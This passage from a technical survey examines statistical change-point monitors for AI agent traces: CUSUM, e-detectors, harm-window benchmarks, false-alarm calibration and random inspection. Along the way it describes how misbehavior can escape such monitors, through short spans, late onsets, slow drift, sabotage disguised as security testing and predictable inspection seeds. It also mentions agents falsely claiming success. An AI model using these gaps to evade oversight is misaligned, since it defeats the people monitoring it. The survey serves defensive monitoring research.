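The closest full test of these ideas on language-model text concerns hallucination, not misbehavior. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the words that the source material didn't support. The test set had 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained a hallucination. Itkin treated the first marked token as the onset.

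Itkin's detectors use 33 signals for each token, including text statistics and the probability the model assigned to it. He estimated D at about 3.5 nats per token. For an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of D gave a bound of 1.6 tokens.

The best detector was what Itkin calls a learned CUSUM. A small recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads each token, learned from labeled text to score how likely the current token was to be hallucinated. He used its score directly and also added it up with Page's formula. These are the results at an average run length of 100 tokens:

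| Detector | Mean delay for onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, score used directly | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM caught under a third of the onsets and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those, about nine times the bound. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The fastest detector in the table also caught the fewest onsets, so its short delay partly reflects which cases it caught.

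Even these results come with a false alarm rate far too high for monitoring long traces. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens is roughly one per answer. The same rate would produce 10,000 false alarms on a safe million-token trace. Limiting false alarms to one per 250 such traces would require 19.4 nats of evidence instead of 4.6, and a typical hallucinated span has only about 11 tokens from which to gather it.

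Itkin also measured where the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one, also without memory, saved 12.9 tokens. Adding the CUSUM formula to the nonlinear classifier saved another 4.5. Replacing that classifier with the recurrent network saved the last 1.9, which was within the noise. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from better scores for single tokens, and about a quarter from accumulating those scores across tokens.

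The mathematics explains why scores matter so much. When a detector adds up a score that isn't the true log-likelihood ratio, its delay is about ln γ / I, where I is the evidence per token that the score actually captures. I can never exceed D. The network's score captured 0.78 nats of the available 3.5. For scores with a roughly normal distribution,

I ≈ g² / (2σ²),

where g is the gap between the average scores of unsafe and safe tokens, and σ is the standard deviation on safe ones. Doubling the gap cuts the delay to a quarter. Multiplying every score by a constant changes g and σ equally, so it has no effect, and neither does recalibrating the detector's confidence in that way.

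Better scores were hard to get, however. Itkin added a signal that compared each answer with five new answers from the same model. The signal contained 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained network didn't detect onsets any faster. A developer can't assume that adding signals to a monitor will shorten its detection delay.

These results come from one collection of short answers with short unsafe spans. Accumulation could help more when misbehavior continues for many windows and each window contains only a little evidence.

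### Running sums on agent runs

Experiments on agents support that expectation. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) monitored what agents wrote, which tools they called and how certain the model was of its words. A network trained only on healthy runs predicted the next step's measurements, and a separate CUSUM for each type of measurement added up the prediction errors. The highest sum determined the alarm, so stable measurements couldn't dilute a change in another.

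Dubey planted a failure at a known step in each of 1,002 runs and compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that judged each step by its distance from healthy steps. CUSUM caught 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained after the onset, 14 points more when four to eight remained, and 40 points more when nine or more remained. Part of this advantage may come from the prediction network, since the running sum was not the only difference between the two monitors.

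In a collection of failed runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the onset. With the false-alarm rate set at 5% of healthy runs, Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of these failures. It also missed slow drift away from the agent's goal, because every step was still easy to predict from the ones before it.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested CUSUM on an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks and failed 71, and in 64 of those failures it claimed success at the end. The monitor combined six signals, including screen changes, the number of tokens written and phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. At each step, it subtracted 0.5 from the combined score and added the result to a running sum, so that ordinary steps lowered the sum.

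Kumar and colleagues used successful runs to set the alarm threshold, limiting false alarms to 10% of those runs. The alarm went off on 6.6% of the successful runs and caught 42.3% of the failures, at a median of 31 steps before the end. Nobody had labeled where the failures began, so they counted back from the end. The 31 steps are therefore the time left to intervene, not the delay in detecting the failure.

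On separate test runs at the same limit, the monitor using all six signals caught 41% of the failures. A CUSUM that used only the number of tokens caught 34%, as did an alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps. At a 5% limit, the token count did slightly better than the full monitor, catching 27% against 24%. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so much of the apparent detection may just reflect the agent taking too long. The monitor caught none of the failures on document and media-player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

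Both studies concern ordinary failures by agents that weren't trying to evade a monitor. For failures that software can check, adding up suspicion may not be the best method. On one of Dubey's datasets, simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, caught 60% of the failures without flagging any of 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the healthy runs.

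When runs are short, sequential alarms can miss real misbehavior or catch it late. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applied change detection to recorded runs of tool-using agents, with one observation per task. One monitor stopped 31 of 48 four-task sequences, after an average delay of 2.7 tasks, and the other 17 ended before any alarm. The monitor reduced the average number of violations per sequence only from 2.00 to 1.56.

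There is less evidence from pure reasoning text. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar running sum to decide when a small model should redo part of its reasoning. It notes that labeled change points, whether synthetic or marked by people, would allow direct measurement of recall and delay.

Yao Xie's *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* proposes using such alarms on a larger scale. Each observation is a complete interaction, made up of the prompt, the response and any feedback from the user or a tool. The developer scores each interaction for a property such as reliability or refusal behavior, and a change detector checks the scores for a lasting shift, for instance after a model update. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. This would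 complement monitoring single traces, because an update that makes an agent cheat slightly more often may be visible only across thousands of traces. The article reports no experiment.

### Unknown distributions

In practice, developers know neither f₀ nor f₁. The common substitute for a log-likelihood ratio is a suspicion score minus a constant k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

The choice of k matters on long traces. Itkin set it halfway between the average scores of safe and hallucinated tokens, so that safe text pulls the sum down. *SafeDream* (2026), a monitor for attacks spread over several conversation turns, subtracts the average safe score instead. Its sum therefore has no tendency to fall in a safe conversation, and random variation moves it away from zero by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of turns. A short conversation may end before this causes a false alarm,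 but a trace with hundreds of windows may be long enough to trigger one.

E-detectors provide a false-alarm guarantee without requiring the full distributions. An e-detector is any non-negative running number whose expected value on a safe trace, whenever the monitor stops, is at most the expected number of windows observed so far. This generalizes the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, which rises by one per safe window on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches γ, the average run length, meaning the expected number of windows before a false alarm, is at least γ.

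For a monitor that outputs only flags, the construction is simple. Let z be 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean window, and replace the likelihood ratio with

1 + b(z − 0.02).

If the chance of a flag on each safe window is at most 2%, this factor averages at most 1 for any positive b that keeps it from becoming negative. With b = 19.4, it equals 20 for a flag and 0.612 for a clean window, which matches the example monitor's likelihood ratio. The example's false-alarm guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the monitor flagging 40% of unsafe windows. A different percentage would change only the delay.

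The best b depends on that share. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the developer can try many values of b at once. Averaging ten lowers the log of the e-detector by at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats compared with using the best value alone, which delays the example monitor's alarm by at most about 2.5 windows. *E-detectors* extends the method to any score with known limits and gives explicit upper bounds on the worst average delay.

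Conformal martingales remove even the need to know the safe flag rate. They compare each new score with the earlier scores from the same trace and keep only its rank. If all the scores are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. Let p be the share of scores at least as high as the new one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the factor

0.15 × p^(−0.85)

in one simulation. It is about 2.9 for a score in the top 3% and 0.27 for one in the middle, and it averages 1 on safe traces. A run of unusually high scores therefore multiplies the evidence quickly.

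Multiplying these factors from the start of the trace has the same flaw as the plain sum, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can then grow in proportion to the length of the safe opening. They instead start a new product at every possible onset and combine the products, as Shiryaev–Roberts does. In a simulation where the average observation rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting shortened the delay about 350-fold for the latest onset they tried. For a given average run length γ, the delay approaches Lorden's ln γ / D, even though the method does not require knowing either distribution.

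A developer who prefers to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as Ville's inequality does, has to give later onsets smaller weights. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if that chance is at most α, the delay for some late onsets must grow at least in proportion to ln(t/α)/D, where t is roughly the time of the onset. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions. For the example monitor, an onset ten times later adds about 2.5 windows to the delay.

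### Dependent scores

Suppose the overlap between windows makes the example monitor's false flags always come in neighboring pairs, and 1% of windows start a pair. The flag rate is still 2%, but two pairs close together now trigger the alarm, which previously took four separate false flags. The average run length falls from around 100,000 windows to roughly 1,600, well below the guaranteed 10,000. The guarantee fails because the chance of a false flag is much higher than 2% in a window that follows another false flag.

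Itkin's scores were even more dependent, with a correlation of 0.94 between neighboring tokens. Dependence also reduces the information in each observation, so he calls his 1.3-token bound optimistic.

Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, handle overlapping windows of sensor data by choosing the threshold from simulated safe sequences. They build these sequences from blocks of consecutive real scores, which preserves the dependence between neighboring scores. A developer with many safe traces can more simply calibrate the threshold on complete runs, as Kumar and colleagues did for CUSUM. This works as long as future runs resemble the calibration runs.

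A monitor calibrated on one model often works poorly on another. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one open model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished failures from successes, with an AUC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885. Kumar and colleagues saw the false-alarm rate triple when they gave their agent a stronger planning model.

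### Harmless changes of topic

A change detector responds to any lasting rise in the scores, and many rises are harmless. Scores may rise, for instance, when an agent finishes writing documentation and starts testing the security of a login system. If the example monitor again flags 10% of windows in such work, the sum still tends to fall, but four flags in nine windows are no longer rare. The average run length drops to about 230 windows, or one false alarm in every six traces made up of this work.

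Distribution-free methods don't solve this problem. Conformal martingales assume that safe scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and a change of topic breaks that assumption just as misbehavior does. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that the false-alarm guarantee can fail badly when the assumption doesn't hold. It replayed e-detectors on 135 clean runs of a system that kept adapting itself. With a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised at least 193 alarms in every run, with a median of 320. The guarantee also covers only the first false alarm, not how many follow if the monitor restarts after each one.

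Sliding-window trackers adapt by discarding old observations. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track a prediction system's error rate and raise an alarm when it exceeds a set limit. Using only recent observations shortens the delay after a late shift but makes false alarms more likely, because a few misleading observations have more influence. In their tests on image and sensor data, a simple running average followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. Their betting method kept false alarms within the allowed limit but raised alarms later.

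Forgetting is riskier when the monitor also draws its baseline from recent text. Such a monitor would eventually treat the login tests as normal, but it would come to treat cheating as normal too. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that once both the recent reference and the current window contain only text from after the change, the difference between them is zero. If the detector hasn't kept its earlier evidence, it may then miss the change permanently. An agent that changes its behavior slowly enough could stay close to its recent baseline throughout.

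A fixed baseline for each kind of work avoids that. The developer would estimate the flag rate separately for documentation, security tests and so on, and the monitor would use the rate that fits the current window. In the example, security work can look suspicious even when it is honest, so a flag during it would count for ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 nats instead of 3.00. The average evidence per unsafe window would drop to 0.31 nats, and the delay would triple to about 30 windows. The method also depends on classifying the work correctly, and an agent that can make sabotage look like a security test would get the more lenient baseline.

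## Measuring whether the alarm came in time

Suppose an agent commits to stealing data at token 600,000 of a long trace and sends the data out at token 700,000. An alarm at token 650,000 can stop the theft, one at token 900,000 comes too late, and one at token 50,000 interrupts honest work. All three count as successes under recall, which measures only whether the monitor flagged the trace. AUC also leaves out timing when it is computed from each trace's highest score.

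### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) scores where in a trace a monitor raises the alarm, using about 6,200 agent traces. In 1,164 of them, a user splits a harmful job into parts, as in the earlier example of stealing a company's financial data. In another 1,881, the agent obeys a prompt injection in a tool result. The rest are harmless tasks, prompt injections that the agent refuses, and copies of the split-up attacks in which the agent refuses partway through. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model, wrote most of the text.

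The harm window opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. In the data theft, the window runs from message 25 to 68. A flag at message 14, where the agent drafts the phishing email, is too early, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of safe traces. These are the results for four monitors that used Gemma 4:

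| What the monitor judged | Split-up attacks: AUC | Flagged at all | First flag in window | Injections: AUC | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 62.4% |
| The intent of all tasks so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – |
| The agent's current action, given the whole prefix | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 94.9% |
| Quotes extracted from the prefix | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 90.0% |

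Flags were easy to time on the injections because everything before the planted instruction is harmless and the agent obeys it immediately. On the split-up attacks, the best monitor placed its first flag in the window only half the time. The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. On injections, it performed close to chance because the safe traces also contain the planted instruction and differ only in that the agent ignores it. At every usable threshold, it falsely flagged at least 63% of safe traces.

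Part of that monitor's poor timing comes from the scoring rule. The monitor often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it, but the window starts with the agent's message, so these flags fell outside it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

### Mostly early, rarely late

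The table somewhat overstates performance, since each figure uses the threshold that gave the best result in hindsight. With a threshold fixed beforehand on other safe traces, the monitor that judged extracted quotes first flagged 38% of split-up attacks within the window, 52% too early and 2% too late, and missed 8%.

Raising the threshold can improve this score because it can remove an early flag, so that a later one counts as the first. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks may therefore make the timing look worse.

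Early flags weren't necessarily mistakes, though. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one was plainly spurious. The labels exclude preparation by design, so the share of flags in the window is a lower limit on useful detection. The labels are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5 chose the start of each window, and a second model chose the same message in only 27 of 40 traces. Starting each window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

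Flagging preparation can cause false alarms. In one set of traces, the agent refuses just when it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But the user was still trying to do harm, so a company looking for abusive users might want them.

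Half of the split-up attacks include unrelated, harmless requests. Each gap between consecutive harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing one, which raised the average length from 30 to 42 messages. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, this changed the share of first flags in the window by between −5 and +3 percentage points, and recall fell by 1 to 5 points for every monitor. These results are encouraging, but the monitors read either the whole prefix or one message at a time, so the experiment didn't test attacks too long to fit in a sliding window. Adding a dozen messages also doesn't test what happens after hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

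### Two monitors on five traces

A flag on the first message of the harm window gets the same credit as a flag on the last. In the data theft, a monitor that first reacted at message 67 would get full credit, although by then the agent had sent the phishing emails, collected passwords and logged in as an employee. Measuring the delay from the onset would distinguish early flags from late ones, but researchers define delay in several ways, and the choice of definition can change which monitor comes out ahead.

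Suppose five unsafe traces are each one million tokens long, and the first alarm stops the run. All positions in this table are in thousands of tokens:

| Trace | Onset | Goal carried out | Monitor A's alarm | Monitor B's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | none | 210 |
| 2 | 300 | 450 | none | 380 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 | 520 | 100 |
| 4 | 700 | 760 | 710 | 800 |
| 5 | 900 | 950 | 930 | 970 |

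Monitor A reacts quickly but misses two traces. Monitor B flags every trace, but more slowly, and its alarm on trace 3 comes before any misbehavior occurs.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces flagged anywhere | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | B |
| Mean delay from onset, misses left out | 20,000 tokens | 90,000 tokens | A |
| Mean delay from onset, misses counted to the end of the trace | 332,000 tokens | 90,000 tokens | B |
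| Mean position of the alarm, as a share of the trace | 72% | 49% | B |
| First alarm in the harm window | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

The delays leave out B's premature alarm. Counting it as a miss would raise B's third figure to 172,000 tokens, which is still lower than A's.

Leaving out misses rewards a monitor for catching only the easy cases. Counting them to the end of the trace fixes that, but the average then depends heavily on how much text happened to follow the onset. (Itkin's hallucination detector looked about five times slower with misses counted.)

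Schirmer and colleagues measured the alarm's position as a share of the trace, which is the worst choice for late onsets. A's 72% does not measure how quickly it reacted, because the traces it caught went wrong late. B's false alarm improved its average, which would otherwise have been 59%. The measure's advantage is that nobody has to label the onset. Where labels exist, it is safer to report the shares of traces flagged before the onset, flagged after it and missed, and to give the delay only for those flagged after it.

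Counting from the start of a text causes similar trouble. If a trace turns unsafe after 300,000 tokens, a monitor can flag it within its first two sentences only by raising a false alarm. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that checks a model's output after each sentence. Across five benchmarks, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On one of these benchmarks, which contains reasoning followed by an answer, Llama Guard 3 flagged 74.8% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 31.1% for GPT-5.5. But Llama Guard also flagged 59.4% of the safe responses, compared with 7.35% for GPT-5.5, so many of its early flags may have had little to do with what the response said.

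### Guards that stop harmless text

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether guards stop a response before it becomes unsafe. The researchers had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate, and treated the first marked token as the start of the unsafe content. They then recorded where each of three guards would have stopped the response.

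Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, two guards trained on labels for individual tokens, tended to stop responses before the unsafe text appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the guards reacting to single keywords. On BeaverTails, a collection of chat responses, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream had a higher F1 score for whole responses than NExT-Guard (84.2 against 81.2), so that score did not reveal the timing problem.

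NExT-Guard needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, most of which are inactive on any given token. The method takes each feature's highest value in each sample text, compares these values between safe and unsafe samples, and keeps the 32 or so features that best separate the two groups. During generation, it adds up the weighted values of these features at each token and stops the response when the sum exceeds a threshold.

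NExT-Guard's stopping points had roughly the same distribution as the marked onsets. This is weaker evidence of good timing than a small delay on each response would be, because a guard that stopped one response too early and another too late could produce the same distribution. The responses were also ordinary chat answers. In a million-token trace, a guard that reacts to keywords would have far more chances to stop on harmless text.

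### Good ranking without useful alarms

A monitor can rank texts well and still raise few useful alarms. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small monitors on agent traces to predict, after each step, whether the run would fail within the next three steps. They measured ranking by AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

The monitor for web-browsing agents had the highest AUPRC of the four, 0.900. But when Huang and colleagues set its threshold to flag at most 10% of successful calibration runs, it flagged 28.7% of the failing runs, and only 0.7% before the last few steps. The monitor for command-line agents had an AUPRC of 0.557 but flagged 96.5% of failing runs, 17.8% of them early.

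Much of the difference in AUPRC came from the data, because random scores get an AUPRC equal to the share of positive examples. The browsing runs averaged 8.6 steps and mostly failed, so 36.3% of their prefixes counted as close to failure, compared with 7.0% for the command-line runs. AUPRC also treats every prefix as a separate example, whereas an alarm policy depends on the highest score in each successful run.

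A later version of the paper added more browsing runs and compared two training targets. One was failure within three steps, as before, and the other was failure at any later point. In this table, the last column is the average share of the run remaining at the alarm, with missed failures counted as zero:

| Agents' work | Failure to predict | Failing runs flagged before the last step | Run remaining |
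|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Within three steps | 51% | 4% |
| | At any point | 66% | 40% |
| Customer service | Within three steps | 99.7% | 17% |
| | At any point | 88% | 55% |
| Coding | Within three steps | 74% | 6% |
| | At any point | 70% | 56% |
| Command line | Within three steps | 96% | 22% |
| | At any point | 88% | 62% |

These monitors flagged between 7% and 12% of successful runs. Training them to predict failure at any point gave much more time to react, but they usually missed a few more failures. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training data, so the monitors may partly have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. They could then raise an alarm because a task was hard, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. A misbehavior monitor trained the same way might flag every job that involves passwords, whether or not the agent misbehaves.

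Gao (2026) found a similar gap with activation probes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. In one experiment, an agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction. Before the agent's next action, a probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Each test case had ten attempts, and a safe attempt that set off the alarm counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

One probe had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. This is possible because AUC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe examples, while a strict threshold depends only on the safe examples with the highest scores. If 6% of safe traces score higher than every unsafe one and the other 94% score lower, the AUC is 0.94, but a monitor limited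 to 5% false alarms catches no unsafe traces.

Gao's main probe did better with a 10% limit, catching 20 of the 38 cases, but it raised false alarms on 18.7% of cases that contained safe attempts. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, this many false alarms would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring, so the data had probably shifted. The exact catch rates are uncertain because the experiment used one agent model and one type of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

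Choosing the probe with the best AUC can also make the alarms worse. In another test, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Gao trained a version that focused on low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised fewer false alarms. A version for the 5% limit failed, with recall falling from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't a reliable improvement. Still, the result at the 10% limit shows why developers should compare probes at the false-alarm rate they plan to use.

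### What counts as one false alarm

A false-alarm rate means little unless we know whether it is per attempt or per case. Gao gives the example of a probe that flags 5% of safe attempts. With ten independent attempts per case, it raises a false alarm on 40.1% of cases. If the attempts are not independent, the per-case rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

The same applies to windows. Suppose a monitor reads million-token traces in 39 overlapping windows and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe windows, with independent errors. A company runs 10,000 such traces a day. Its false-alarm rate looks very different in each unit:

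| Unit | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Token | One flagged window per 25.6 million tokens of trace |
| Window | 0.1% |
| Trace | 1 − 0.999³⁹ = 3.8% |
| Day | About 380 traces to review |

At ten minutes per review, the false alarms would take more than 60 hours a day to review. If one trace in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor always catches it, only one of about 380 reviews concerns real misbehavior. Better recall can't raise that fraction much, since there is only one unsafe trace to find.

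For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm on only about one safe trace in 10,000, or 0.00026% of windows. Confirming such a low rate is difficult in itself. Even if the monitor flags none of m safe test traces, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α only if

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

For α = 0.01%, that takes about 30,000 safe traces, or 30 billion tokens at this length. A limit of 5% takes only 59 traces, but one of Gao's experiments, on agents working in a web application, had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. The method therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

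The base-rate problem is hard to see on benchmarks because so many of their traces are unsafe. If half of the traces are unsafe, a monitor that catches 94% of them and flags 10% of safe ones will be correct in about 90% of its alarms. If one trace in 10,000 is unsafe, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 will be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate per safe trace instead of the F1 score, which depends on the share of unsafe traces.

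Their 10% limit on false alarms is still far too loose for routine human review, and most of the monitors couldn't meet a much stricter one. In five of six combinations of monitor and attack type with Gemma 4, no usable threshold kept false alarms to 2% of safe traces. The monitors scored each message from 1 to 10, and too many safe traces reached 10. Since a developer can't raise the threshold above 10, these monitors would need finer scores or a second check.

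### Thresholds for traces of different lengths

The 3.8% rate applies only to million-token traces. A trace of 84,000 tokens, about the average in *Interlock*, needs three of the same windows, so the monitor would raise a false alarm on 0.3% of safe traces of that length. If the company runs 9,000 safe traces of that length and 1,000 of a million tokens, it gets about 27 false alarms from the short traces and 38 from the long ones. The overall rate of 0.65% describes neither group well.

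A developer can instead set a separate threshold for each group of traces of similar length, using safe traces from that group. To limit false alarms to 1% of traces in both groups, the monitor could flag about 0.33% of safe windows in the short traces but only 0.026% in the long ones.

The stricter threshold makes the monitor less sensitive, so it might catch sabotage in a short trace but miss the same act in a long one. If misbehavior is equally likely in every window and each alarm only leads to a brief review, it makes more sense to use the same threshold everywhere and accept more reviews of long traces. If an alarm stops the run, a limit per trace works better because the longest jobs would otherwise rarely finish.

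Matching lengths is also harder while the agent is still working, because the trace's final length is unknown. A threshold that tightens as the trace grows would again delay detection of misbehavior that starts late.

Another option is to limit the chance of a false alarm within any stretch of a fixed length. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, do this for daily smartphone data that might reveal a change in a patient's behavior. They simulate many sequences with no change, record the most extreme result in each and set the cutoff so that only the permitted share of sequences would cause an alarm. The cutoff for a 14-day stretch was stricter than for a 7-day one, but it still detected more real changes than a cutoff set by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of days. Dividing this way is too cautious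 when the daily tests share most of their data.

A monitor's developer could apply the same procedure to stretches of real safe traces. With stretches of 39 windows and a limit of 1%, a safe run of ten million tokens would still have up to about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

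## Unsafe content in the worst place for the monitor

A monitor that catches 80% of unsafe traces in a test may catch far fewer later if the misbehavior appears at different positions in the trace. A worst-case guarantee is usually lower than the test average, but it holds wherever the unsafe span lies. How reliably a monitor can catch an unsafe span depends on the span's position, its length and how thinly its evidence is spread.

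### Known odds and the least favorable onset

The Shiryaev rule requires the probability that misbehavior starts at each point in the trace. Lorden's criterion avoids this requirement by measuring a rule's detection delay when misbehavior starts at the worst point for that rule.

If a monitor weights each possible onset by its assumed probability, as in the earlier example with 400 windows, underestimating the true onset's probability delays the alarm. An onset that the developer thought 100 times less likely than the others starts with a hundredth of their weight, so the monitor needs another ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence to detect it. For the example monitor, which flags 2% of safe windows and 40% of unsafe ones, that takes about five more unsafe windows. CUSUM avoids this delay because it treats every onset alike, but it also can't use the fact that agents often misbehave late in the trace.

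Past traces are a reasonable guide to where accidental misbehavior will appear, but a poor one when an attacker or the agent itself chooses the position, because either can adapt that choice to the monitor. The monitor's performance at its weakest positions then matters more than its average performance. For example, Martin and Roger's monitors missed up to 30 times as many attacks when the attacks followed a long harmless opening.

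### Random inspection

Suppose a finished trace has 20 chunks of 50,000 tokens, and the developer's budget lets a monitor read only four of them. If the monitor always reads the last four, it will see any unsafe content in those chunks but none in the other 16. If it reads four at random, each chunk has a 20% chance of being read.

No plan that reads four of the 20 chunks can guarantee more than a 20% chance of reading an unsafe chunk wherever it appears. The 20 chunks' chances of being read always add up to four, so the lowest is at most 4/20. Reading the last four is still better on average if they contain more than a fifth of unsafe chunks. A compromise is to always read the last two and choose two of the other 18 at random, which gives each of those 18 an 11% chance of being read.

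Random inspection works better when misbehavior is longer or repeated. If it covers three chunks of a trace, the monitor has a 51% chance of reading at least one of them. If an agent misbehaves in one chunk of each of ten traces, the monitor has an 89% chance of reading at least one of those chunks. But the monitor also has to recognize the misbehavior. If it flags 40% of the unsafe chunks it reads, the guaranteed chance of catching a single unsafe chunk falls from 20% to 8%.

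Game theorists study this problem as inspection games, in which the inspector has limited resources. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why a fixed plan fails against someone who can anticipate it. Whatever fixed plans the two sides choose, one of them would do better by switching, so the only stable outcome is for both to randomize. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many inspections and time periods are left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side intends. If the inspector can commit to this strategy in advance, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This last result assumes that the other side weighs gains against penalties, which a language model may not do.

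The agent must not be able to predict the random draw. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a public random seed does not keep the draw private if an adversary can use the seed to reconstruct it. For a finished trace, software can choose the chunks after the agent has stopped writing.

### Spans too short to add up

The example CUSUM uses 50,000-token windows with a stride of 25,000 and has a threshold of 9.21 nats. Each flag adds about 3.00, so three flags starting from zero give 8.99, and it takes a fourth to trigger the alarm. An unsafe span that touches only three windows therefore can't trigger it, even if the monitor flags all three.

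This applies to every span that the overlap guarantees will fit inside a single window, which means any span of up to 25,001 tokens, wherever it lies. The monitor can read all of the misbehavior at once and flag it, but the CUSUM still won't raise the alarm.

Statisticians call a temporary change a transient change, and they have built tests for it that use only recent data. A finite moving average adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last few windows. A window-limited CUSUM considers only onsets within the last few windows. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that the two tests perform equally well as the permitted false-alarm probability approaches zero, if the window-limited CUSUM uses the best varying threshold. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) gives upper bounds on false alarms and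 lower bounds on detection for both tests, wherever the change starts.

For the example monitor, a moving average over three windows with a threshold of 5.5 nats raises the alarm when the monitor has flagged two of the last three windows. This table shows the chance of an alarm before the unsafe span ends, assuming independent errors and a CUSUM that starts at zero:

| Unsafe windows in a row | CUSUM | Two flags in three windows |
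|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 16% |
| 3 | 0% | 35% |
| 4 | 3% | 47% |
| 6 | 18% | 64% |
| 9 | 52% | 81% |

The two-flag rule also raises a false alarm on 2.8% of safe million-token traces, compared with about 0.03% for the CUSUM. A company that runs 10,000 such traces a day would get about 280 false alarms instead of three. The rule can raise far more false alarms when windows overlap. If the same 2% of false flags always came in neighboring pairs, every pair would trigger the rule, and 32% of safe traces would be stopped.

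Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study a stricter goal, in which an alarm counts only if it comes within a set number of observations after the onset. This suits harm that soon becomes irreversible. Their test adds up the likelihood ratios for the onsets that would still count. With a limit of three windows, the sum is

Rₜ = Lₜ + LₜLₜ₋₁ + LₜLₜ₋₁Lₜ₋₂.

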